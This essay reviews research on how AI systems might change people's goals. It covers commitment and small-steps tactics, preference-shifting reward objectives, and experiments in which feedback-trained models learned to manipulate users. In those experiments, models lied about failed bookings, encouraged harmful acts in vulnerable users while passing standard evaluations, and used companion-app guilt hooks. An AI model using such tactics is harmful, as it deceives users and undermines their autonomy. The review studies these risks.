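The advantages that these writers describe would help at particular points in the commitment process.

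| Advantage | The salesperson's position | Where it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of past statements | Forgets, or meets the customer only once | Reminding people of a commitment in their own words |
| Many contacts | Has limited hours | Dividing a large change into many small requests and following up each one |
| Tailoring | Knows little about most customers | Picking a first request that the person will accept and that suits how they like to see themselves |
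| Low cost | Needs a sale to pay for the time | Spending weeks on steps that bring in nothing by themselves |
| Trust | Faces customers who expect a sales pitch | Getting the first yes, and giving a believable account of what it shows about the person |

Tailoring requests to each person may matter most. Snyder and Cunningham's telephone study suggests that a persuader who asks for too much at first can do worse than one who makes no initial request. A system that knows someone well should misjudge how much to ask for less often. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan add in *Can AI persuade us?* that language models respond in real time and adapt to cues in the conversation, so a system could also shrink a request as soon as someone hesitated.

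Some of these advantages could backfire, though. In Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger's experiment, people agreed less often when the same person made a second request straight away, and an assistant is always the same requester. People may also feel little obligation to software. That would weaken any effect that depends on obligation, but people could still draw conclusions about themselves from what they have done.

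### Why a system might change goals unasked

Barnes pointed out that developers could get persuasive systems without wanting them, by training on what she called naive customer feedback. Unlike the argument so far, this doesn't assume that a person or an AI system wants to change people. In this kind of training, known as reinforcement learning, a program adjusts a model to make high-scoring replies more likely, whatever the reason for their scores. If users rate replies highly partly because earlier replies changed what they want, training makes those earlier replies more likely too.

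*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an AI system changing a person's goal. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food, but its developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. As long as she keeps her goal, the assistant gets poor ratings for nagging her about vegetables. It gets better ratings for soothing her worries about her health, and eventually she eats fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the original request.

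Carroll and colleagues study such cases by adapting the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts over time. The standard model consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probabilities of getting from one situation to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The best policy is the rule for choosing actions that gives the highest expected total score. When the reward function represents a person's preferences, the standard model holds those preferences fixed.

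Carroll and colleagues let them vary. They add a variable, θ, for the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how they judge events, including beliefs and emotions. Taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′ now scores R(s, a, s′; θ), and the action can change θ as well as the situation. Different versions of the same person can therefore score the same event differently, so designers have to decide whose scores to add up. Over h steps, three obvious choices are:

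- **Initial preferences:** the sum of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀), where θ₀ is the person's state at the start.
- **Moment-by-moment preferences:** the sum of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), where θₜ is their state at each step.
- **Final preferences:** the sum of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₕ), where θₕ is their state at the end.

### A worked example

Suppose the graduate starts the autumn wanting to be an accountant, and the assistant can follow one of three plans. It can help with accountancy applications, which leaves the graduate's preferences unchanged. It can suggest an hour of tutoring a week, which makes the graduate fairly keen on teaching by spring. Or it can press for full-time volunteering at a school and treat any hesitation as letting the children down, which makes the graduate devoted to teaching by spring. All the ratings below are invented.

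| Plan | Autumn, rated by the autumn self | Autumn, rated by the spring self | Spring, rated by the autumn self | Spring, rated by the spring self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountancy help | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Weekly tutoring | 3 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Pressure to volunteer | −4 | 10 | −4 | 10 |

Adding up the two seasons gives each plan three different totals.

| Plan | Initial preferences | Moment by moment | Final preferences |
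|---|---|---|---|
| Accountancy help | **10** | 10 | 10 |
| Weekly tutoring | 5 (3 + 2) | **12** (3 + 9) | 15 (6 + 9) |
| Pressure to volunteer | −8 (−4 − 4) | 6 (−4 + 10) | **20** (10 + 10) |

Each way of counting preferences leads to a different plan. Counting only the final preferences leads to the harshest one, because the volunteer, now devoted, is grateful for the pressure, and the objections they had in autumn no longer count.

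The number of seasons counted also matters. If the spring ratings repeated every season, the moment-by-moment total would be highest for accountancy help over one season, for tutoring over two to seven, and for pressure over nine or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't go back after changing. If the average score after the change is higher than the best average the system could get without it, then over a long enough period, every policy that is best by the moment-by-moment standard changes the person.

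A system that planned only one step ahead would avoid some of this, but not all. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks immediately and loses users' trust only later, so a system with a short horizon would favor it. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

### Eight objectives and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a designer might choose.

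| Objective | Whose preferences count | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It can pay to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | People can get stuck with old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those they would have had without the system | The system can't help them improve on that course, and can still steer them badly |
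| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the system leaves their development alone | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring all later steps | Some influence pays at once, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person, none of whom may do worse than with no system | Often only inaction qualifies |

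Every objective studied either left room for undesirable influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only permissible course. Serving a person's initial preferences looks safest but can still go badly wrong. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he hates it once he becomes one. A system that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

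These counterexamples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. The mathematics also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues describe a man, Bob, whom a system turns into a conspiracy theorist, and point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome. Nora Ammann calls the question of what separates good influence from bad the problem of legitimate value change. Franklin and colleagues suggested consulting people's preferences about how their preferences change, but the model gives people no way to state them.

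Carroll and colleagues argue that current methods resemble some of the riskier objectives. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble real-time reward. Standard chatbot training, in which people compare finished replies, resembles final reward because raters judge a reply after it has affected them. This second resemblance is loose, since a rater comparing two replies has rarely changed much by the time they judge, but it helps explain sycophancy.

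### Experiments on training with user feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a language model on user feedback produces manipulation. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developers had already trained it for safety, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models that played the users.

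In one setting, users talked to a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs or theft and gave high ratings to replies that supported giving in. The model learned to encourage the behaviour. In another, a booking tool failed without users seeing it, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded or to cast doubt on the trip. When users asked political questions, the model learned to agree with their views, even extreme ones.

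The remaining setting comes closest to changing a goal. Simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues admit this set-up was unrealistic. The model also relied on withholding facts, so the result is weak evidence about influence that would work on a well-informed person.

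Most worryingly, when they made only 2 per cent of the therapy users gullible or dependent, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the rest properly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up three quarters of it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but in the booking setting the trained model switched from outright lies to subtler attempts to discourage users from booking.

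Larger models of the time, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour, but the training conversations had only one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten, training became too unstable to produce noticeably more harm. Their experiments therefore support the claim that feedback can teach a model to manipulate people, but not that it teaches a model to manipulate someone over months.

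Later work involved real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a model to predict which of the company's chatbot replies would get a heart emoji, which about one in a thousand did. They then trained versions of the chatbot using these predictions as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and gave the versions to randomly chosen users. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28 per cent more of them than the baseline, and its helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent. A version with a third of that weight received 9.7 per cent more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4 per cent.

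The main change was a more cheerful tone. The most heavily trained version also said goodbye unprompted, with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often leave a heart at the end of a chat. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A chatbot that keeps ending the conversation would struggle to lead someone through a series of small steps over a winter.

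This is reassuring about hearts, but less so about feedback in general. Han and colleagues examined the replies by hand and with software that measures how positive a text is, and neither method would be likely to catch manipulation of one user in fifty. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users may be especially easy to influence. Han and colleagues also suggest training future systems for retention and trust. These signals cover a longer period, which gives a system more time to benefit from changing the user.

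### Objections and replies

Barnes herself raised an evolutionary objection. People who were easy to manipulate presumably fared badly in the past, so we shouldn't expect simple tricks to change anyone's important choices. She added that attempts at mind control, such as the CIA's MKUltra programme, achieved little, and that only about 5 per cent of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. She replied that this evidence is about brief contact with untrusted strangers, whereas people might trust an AI companion and talk to it for years. That distinction seems right, but she conceded that even the influence of friends and partners is hard to measure, so her reply relies on a comparison with something we don't know much about.

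Changing people also takes time, and they usually dislike it at first, which is why the pressure plan did so badly in its first season. The theorem shows that later gains can make up for this, but in the model the person never leaves, and a real graduate could delete the app in October. This objection is weakest against the small-steps method, which works by keeping each request small. With weekly tutoring, the assistant lost only two points in the autumn, compared with nine for pressure.

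Other pressures reward honesty. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a study of models trained to win over simulated audiences, notes that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims. Developers can reward helpfulness and safety directly, as Han and colleagues did, and researchers have proposed penalising systems for changing users' preferences. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, accepts that personalised systems risk manipulating users but argues that universal safety limits can keep that risk manageable.

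These pressures mostly discourage falsehood, though, and the small-steps version of the graduate's story contains none. Accuracy could even help a manipulative system, since Barnes's assistant gains its influence by being right whenever the user can check. Carroll and colleagues add that developers' commercial interests will often conflict with users' well-being. The speaker in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the feedback experiments, says that a system optimised for human feedback has an incentive to get it by any means necessary, which would include honest means whenever those work best. How often they work best is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs a lot between a coding assistant and a romantic companion.

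The objection I find hardest to answer on the theorists' behalf is that feedback may preserve people's goals instead of changing them.

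## Whether AI moves people by information or by other means

The small-steps method only works if AI systems can move people by something other than information. The largest persuasion experiments suggest that AI systems change opinions mainly by giving people a lot of facts. If goals change in the same way, a one-sided briefing on teachers' pay is more likely to change the graduate's goals than an hour of tutoring is.

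### Facts and political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for the information view. Its three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to persuade them of one side, then rated their agreement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

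They also varied the models, their instructions and their post-training, which is the training a model gets after learning from its main body of text.

| What changed | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one of similar size | 3.50 |
| Picking each reply with a program that predicts how persuasive it will be (open models) | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
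| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.59 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.43 |

Post-training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and prompting made them up to 27 per cent more so. The program that picked replies had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations, much as Kokotajlo imagined, but it added only about 0.6 points to the persuasiveness of the leading commercial models.

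The small effect of personalisation counts against the idea that tailoring is the main danger. The models had people's starting opinions and their reasons for them, and some versions also had nine personal details, such as age and party. But the models used this information to tailor arguments. Choosing a first request that a particular person will accept is a different task, which these experiments didn't test.

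The most direct evidence about how the models persuaded people comes from comparing the instructions they were given. Each model received one of eight, most of them based on a theory of persuasion. The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best. Moral reframing, which casts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions about people's experience, both did worse than a bare instruction to be persuasive. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Differences in the number of these claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions, and 75 per cent among models that had only their developers' own post-training.

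Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate, but accuracy fell as persuasion rose. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 78 per cent of the time under other instructions, but only 62 per cent of the time when it was told to use facts. Still, the false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. They think the errors are more likely a by-product of producing so many claims.

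### AI against debaters and canvassers

A second team with many of the same members tested whether skilled people could persuade as well as AI systems (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Their study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used a similar before-and-after design, but each participant chatted with either an AI system or a person, without knowing which. The AI systems beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters included four world champions, and they had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research.

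The researchers then made the AI systems write at the debaters' length and speed. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI systems had been sending nearly 300 words almost instantly. With these limits, the AI systems' lead over debaters who had since received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. Checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, and ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much.

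This is good evidence that volume matters, because the researchers assigned the slower version at random. But it doesn't isolate the effect of facts, because the slower AI systems also wrote less of everything else and made people wait.

The team's last experiment measured donations. After a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something non-political, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 percentage points more of the bonus, and those who talked to the AI system gave 21.3 points more. People who talked to the AI system therefore gave about 15p more each than those who talked to a canvasser.

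The size of this lead reveals little about how the AI system achieved it. The researchers had told the system to describe what a donation achieves, which is a kind of information, and they didn't test other instructions or a slower version. Participants also rated their partners on seven possible reasons for giving, and the AI system scored higher on all of them. The largest gaps were in making concrete plans to act (15.0 points) and in commitment escalation, the feeling of moving from small agreements to larger ones (12.6 points). Information about what donations achieve came third (10.3 points). Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people who feel convinced may rate everything about the conversation highly. Even so, an AI system told to inform people seems to have left them feeling that they had made commitments.

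These effects faded. In follow-ups five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, participants received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. If people had adopted helping children as a goal, it should have shown in these later donations.

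### Whether a flood of facts counts as argument

Rational persuasion requires that people have time to inspect the reasons they are given. In the 2026 experiments, the AI systems made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds, including the time people spent typing. Hardly anyone could check claims at that speed, so even if AI systems persuade people mainly through information, the persuasion is probably not mostly rational.

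Participants don't seem to have filtered out false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether participants felt lied to (0.05). The number of accurate claims also predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims did, but it should have been the better predictor if people were weighing each claim on its merits.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations of why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that suits a particular person, or people may treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The first two are compatible with rational persuasion. The third is much closer to influence that bypasses argument, since the number of facts would persuade people regardless of what the facts were. The experiments can't distinguish between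 these explanations, so there is strong evidence that AI systems persuade with information but much weaker evidence that people reason their way through it.

### Changing opinions and getting people to act

Actions are also hard to explain on the information view. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI systems tried to get people in the UK to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition. The two experiments drew 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. In the second, people who had talked to a persuasive AI system were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group.

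That second experiment compared eight strategies, and it is the most relevant in this literature to the small-steps method because it tested commitment escalation, in which the AI system led people from shared values to stated intentions and then to an explicit pledge. Another strategy, identity labelling, encouraged people to see themselves as people who act on their values, much as the assistant did when it asked the graduate to write a line about who they were.

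Every strategy raised signing. Commitment escalation added 20.6 points, planning when and how to act added 21.2, and combining all the strategies added 23.7. Giving facts about the issue, the best strategy for changing opinions, added the least, at 16.2. Across the strategies, the amount people said they had learned closely tracked the change in their opinions (a correlation of 0.85) but not the change in signing (−0.16).

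These results shouldn't carry too much weight. The gap between the commitment and facts strategies was 4.4 points, with about 1,000 people per strategy, so chance could account for a good part of it. A correlation across eight strategies is also very imprecise. The facts strategy was about four fifths as effective as the commitment strategy, so perhaps most of the effect came from something the strategies shared, such as a few minutes' attention to a cause followed by a request. Participants were also paid to take part, and their chat partner wouldn't change the subject.

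The AI systems changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, but increased signing mainly among people who already had. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to the difference between persuading voters and getting supporters to turn out. On that reading, the AI systems helped people act on aims they already had. That isn't enough to explain the small-steps version of the graduate's story, because the graduate had no settled aim to act on.

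### Google DeepMind's nine studies

These experiments test for persuasion of any kind. Akbulut and colleagues looked specifically for manipulation in nine studies published in March 2026. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. In each country, the studies covered public policy, investment and health supplements.

Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100 and joined one of three groups. In the explicit-steering group, they chatted with a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative cues. In the non-explicit group, the model also had a hidden goal, but the researchers didn't tell it to use the cues and told it not to deceive people or make things up. The control group turned over cards that favoured one side instead of chatting with a model. Everyone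 then rated their opinion again and chose whether to make a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, and whether to give up some of their bonus, for instance as a donation or an investment.

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues counted the share of the model's replies that contained at least one of eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- turning people against an outside group
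- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Another language model counted the cues, and the researchers had checked its judgements against human ones. The count covered only the policy conversations, where 30.3 per cent of replies contained a cue under explicit steering and 8.8 per cent did without such steering. So the model sometimes used these cues unprompted when it had a goal. Fear, hostility to outsiders and guilt were the most common cues.

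They measured efficacy with odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the odds in an AI group divided by the odds in the card group. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If 60 per cent of an AI group signed a petition and 50 per cent of the card group did, the odds would be 1.5 and 1, and the odds ratio 1.5. They used separate tests to check which groups differed by more than chance would explain.

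| Subject | Existing opinion grew stronger | Opinion switched sides | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both AI groups beat the cards | Both AI groups beat the cards | Both AI groups beat the cards | No clear difference |
| Finance | Explicit steering beat non-explicit, and both beat the cards | Both AI groups beat the cards | No clear difference | Both AI groups beat the cards |
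| Health | The non-explicit group did worse than the cards | Explicit steering beat both other groups | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its built-in caution about health made it repetitive, and participants did find it duller on that topic. But the health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they took the form of reviews from other people, so the model was compared with a stronger baseline.

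Outcomes in India also differed from those in the UK or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, whereas most comparisons between the UK and the United States showed no clear difference. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to make both kinds of commitment, even though their existing opinions strengthened less. This is another sign that people's behavior can change without a change in their opinions.

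The policy studies show most clearly that how often a model uses these cues is only weakly linked to how well it influences people. Explicit steering more than tripled the rate of cues, yet the two AI groups didn't differ clearly on any outcome. Within individual conversations, appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change of opinion, while encouraging hostility to outsiders and doubt about one's surroundings was associated with more. No cue was clearly related to the practical choices. These correlations are hard to interpret because the model may have appealed to guilt when people were already resisting.

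The study doesn't show that influence without argument fails, because its eight cues don't include commitment pressure. The closest cue is pressure to conform, which concerns what other people do rather than what the person has said before. The graduate's small-steps assistant would therefore score zero for propensity, however well it worked. This gap matters beyond the study because Google DeepMind has reported results from these tests in its safety documents for new models.

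The order of the tasks also resembles a foot-in-the-door experiment. In the policy studies, the researchers first asked people to sign a petition and, if they agreed, to write a statement of support. They then asked for a donation. Every group went through the same tasks, so the results can't show whether agreeing to the first task made people more willing to do the next.

### Assistants with hidden aims

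In two other experiments, assistants pursued a hidden aim in conversations about everyday decisions. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people made-up dilemmas about either purchases or emotional problems. Each dilemma had one good option and three harmful ones. One assistant tried to help, a second secretly aimed to steer people towards a harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus a set of established psychological tactics, such as charm and guilt trips.

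In the emotional dilemmas, people moved to a harmful option in 12.8 per cent of cases with the helpful assistant, 42.3 per cent with the second assistant and 41.5 per cent with the third, both of which had hidden aims. In the purchasing dilemmas, people moved to a harmful option in about 60 per cent of cases with each of the assistants with hidden aims. The figure for the helpful assistant is less certain because Sabour and colleagues report 35.8 per cent in their summary and 28.3 per cent in their results.

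The tactics did not increase the number of harmful choices. The second assistant did just as well without a list of tricks, which could support the information view, but it was still free to flatter people or play on their worries, and language models can do both without instructions. The comparison with the helpful assistant doesn't settle the question either, because that assistant differed from the manipulative ones in what it recommended as well as how. More than three quarters of participants found even the manipulative assistants helpful, so some may simply have taken bad advice from a source they trusted.

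In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and the UK discuss an everyday question of their choice with GPT-4o. Some versions of the chatbot had a harmful hidden incentive, such as making overwork seem normal, encouraging people to rely on the chatbot or steering them towards spending. Others had a benign hidden incentive, such as encouraging rest or pointing out cheaper choices. The harmful versions shifted people's beliefs about 10 points on a 100-point scale in the intended direction, while the benign versions shifted them by roughly zero.

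The benign messages may have moved people less because many already agreed with them and had little room to move. Shen and colleagues prefer this explanation to the idea that people are easier to corrupt than to improve, and it seems right. Giving the model a profile of the person's values and personality made no significant difference, in line with the small effect in the political experiments. The researchers also tried several existing methods of detecting manipulation, but none tracked how far beliefs had moved. This fits Akbulut and colleagues' finding that counting suspicious phrases is a poor guide to effects.

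Some of these beliefs are closer to goals than an opinion about fuel duty is. A person who comes to think overwork is normal, for example, may well work more. But Shen and colleagues measured beliefs right after one conversation and did not record what people did afterwards.

### Arguing back, and saying goodbye

Experiments that keep the persuader the same but change what people think it is provide better evidence that AI moves people by means other than information. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies with S. Jung in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against their starting view. People who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more.

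In pilot studies, people described AI systems as having no real opinions, or as having opinions nobody could change. Tomaino thinks they therefore saw little point in arguing. If so, the model gained influence without offering better reasons, because people resisted its reasons less. Participants in the canvasser experiments didn't know whether their partner was an AI system, so those results may understate the advantage AI systems have when people do know, as most users of chat assistants do.

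Some companion apps influence people without arguing. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what these apps do when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short conversations across six popular apps, ending each with a goodbye. The apps answered 37 per cent of the goodbyes with an emotional hook. Some hooks played on guilt, with lines like "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave", and others hinted at a secret or a new selfie.

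Experiments with 3,300 American adults then tested the same tactics. The tactics increased people's engagement after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed because they were curious, or because they were annoyed and wanted to answer back, rather than out of enjoyment. The tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app.

This is clear evidence that an AI system can change behaviour without giving reasons. However, people who had been about to leave just sent a few more messages, and their annoyance suggests that their aims hadn't changed. Guilt also did worse than other cues in the Google DeepMind studies, where the task was to change an opinion. Perhaps guilt is better at delaying people than at convincing them. But a person who stays longer gives the app more chances to ask for something else.

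### Why the two sets of results are hard to compare

The experiments that point to information mostly test opinions on public policy. Many people know little about these subjects and have no personal stake in them, so a new fact can easily change their rating. The experiments that point to other means mostly involve personal choices, relationships or the wish to end a chat, where facts count for less. Both sets of results could well be right about their own subjects. The graduate's choice involves both facts, such as pay and vacancies, and the question of who they want to be, which facts can't settle.

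Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, divides AI influence into deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking. This division helps explain why the studies' results are hard to compare. A companion app might be bad at arguing about tax but very good at getting someone to come back the next day, and a test of one ability would not measure the other.

The studies also use different comparison groups. Hackenburg and colleagues compare persuasive conversations with non-political ones, Akbulut and colleagues with one-sided cards, and Sabour and colleagues with good advice. A model may beat the cards because it holds a conversation, since in the 2025 political experiments a chat was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message from the same model. The same assistant could therefore seem much more influential in one study than in another.

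A deeper problem is that nearly all these researchers varied the model's instructions, which only loosely control what it says. A model told to seek a commitment will also mention facts, and one told to give facts will also ask people whether they agree. In the charity experiment, the system instructed to inform people scored higher than the canvassers on commitment escalation. Comparing instructions therefore tends to hide differences between the routes, which may partly explain why the eight petition strategies had similar results.

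Finally, most of these experiments use one or a few short conversations, which leaves little time for a commitment to affect people. Studies of writing assistants examine the first small act more closely, and an eight-week field experiment follows people for longer.

### An experiment that would separate the routes

The petition study is a good starting point because it assigned strategies at random and measured a real action. A better test would control the content of the conversations and follow people for longer. Suppose researchers recruited people undecided between teaching and accountancy and randomly assigned them to four groups.

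| | No small steps | Small steps |
|---|---|---|
| **No facts** | Chats about something unrelated | Writes a line about themselves, agrees to an hour's tutoring and reports back |
| **Facts** | Reads and discusses 12 checked facts that favour teaching | Does both |

The researchers would write the facts in advance, so the number and accuracy of the claims couldn't vary. In the small-steps script, the AI system would not be allowed to give any reasons for teaching, and someone would check the transcripts for any that slipped in. Everyone would know they were talking to an AI system, as they do in ordinary use. If AI moved people only by giving them information, the small steps would have no added effect in either row.

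The tutoring complicates this because it also gives people information. A fifth group could do the same hour of tutoring for pay, without writing anything about themselves or reporting back. Since payment weakens the effect of a first act, this group would get the experience with much less of the commitment. If its members became as keen on teaching as those in the small-steps group, experience would be a better explanation than commitment.

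A month later, the researchers could give everyone the strongest accurate case for accountancy. It should fairly easily win back people who had been persuaded by facts, but people who had come to see themselves as teachers should be harder to move, unless they had also thought up their own reasons for teaching. The researchers could ask about those reasons beforehand. At the same point, the assistant would stop contacting half of the small-steps group. If that half's interest in teaching faded while the other half's lasted, they had probably been keeping up the tutoring for the assistant's sake.

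For the main measure, a separate organisation would ask people after six months what they were working towards, and check their answers against applications and hours spent in classrooms. The researchers would need about 4,000 people across the four main groups for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 4.4-point rise in applications from the small steps, which is the gap between commitment and facts in the petition study. They would need about 16,000 to detect a difference of the same size in how well the steps worked with and without the facts. Both numbers would have to be higher to allow for dropouts. An ethics committee would probably object to an attempt to steer people's careers, so a first version might use a smaller goal, such as which of two languages to learn.

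## What happens when an AI gets people to write, agree or act first

The graduate in the small-steps version began by writing a line about themselves and then agreed to an hour of tutoring. Researchers have tested parts of that sequence using software in the assistant's role. Some measured what people thought after writing with an AI system's help, and others tested whether people who carry out a small request from a chatbot or website then agree to a larger one.

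### Writing with a biased assistant

Many email programs and word processors now suggest how to finish a sentence. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such suggestions change the writer's opinion as well as the text. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had help from GPT-3, an early large language model, instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. When a writer paused, a suggestion appeared about a second and a half later. The writer could accept it word by word, ask for another or keep typing.

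People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue for it as people writing alone, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. Each assistant shifted opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations, slightly less than writing an essay did in Vaidis and colleagues' replication. Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for opinions before the task, because stating a view might have committed people to it.

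Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, with two preregistered experiments involving 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, and others got suggestions from GPT-3.5, each about 24 words long and in favour of testing. Another group read a list of the AI system's arguments, then wrote without suggestions.

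In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, took a liberal or a conservative position depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued by claiming that the death penalty violates the US Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The researchers had recorded everyone's opinions weeks earlier.

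People who wrote with the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who wrote alone. In the second experiment, their answers had also changed from the ones they gave before writing, while the control group's had not. The main gap in the 2023 study was that it lacked this before-and-after measurement.

Few people noticed the bias. About three quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. In the 2023 experiment, people were more likely to notice the bias when the assistant disagreed with them, but even then only 30 per cent called its suggestions unbalanced. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift.

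These assistants were far more one-sided than ordinary ones. Raters judged that 86 per cent of the full sentences GPT-3 suggested in 2023 supported the view the researchers had chosen. Jakesch and colleagues say they wanted a strong bias to find out how much influence was possible. An email program not instructed to favour a view would probably shift people's opinions less, and not always in the same direction. The researchers measured opinions soon after the writing, so it is unclear whether the shift lasts for weeks or grows with repeated use.

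### Whether people adopt what they have written

Williams-Ceci is cautious about the obvious explanation, that people come to believe what they have written. She says the team did not design the experiments to identify the cause (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). She lists three candidates: dissonance, self-perception, and the possibility that the assistant's arguments are still fresh in people's minds when they answer the survey. Dissonance and self-perception would both involve consistency pressure. Fresh arguments would be closer to the information view, since the assistant would be supplying one side's points.

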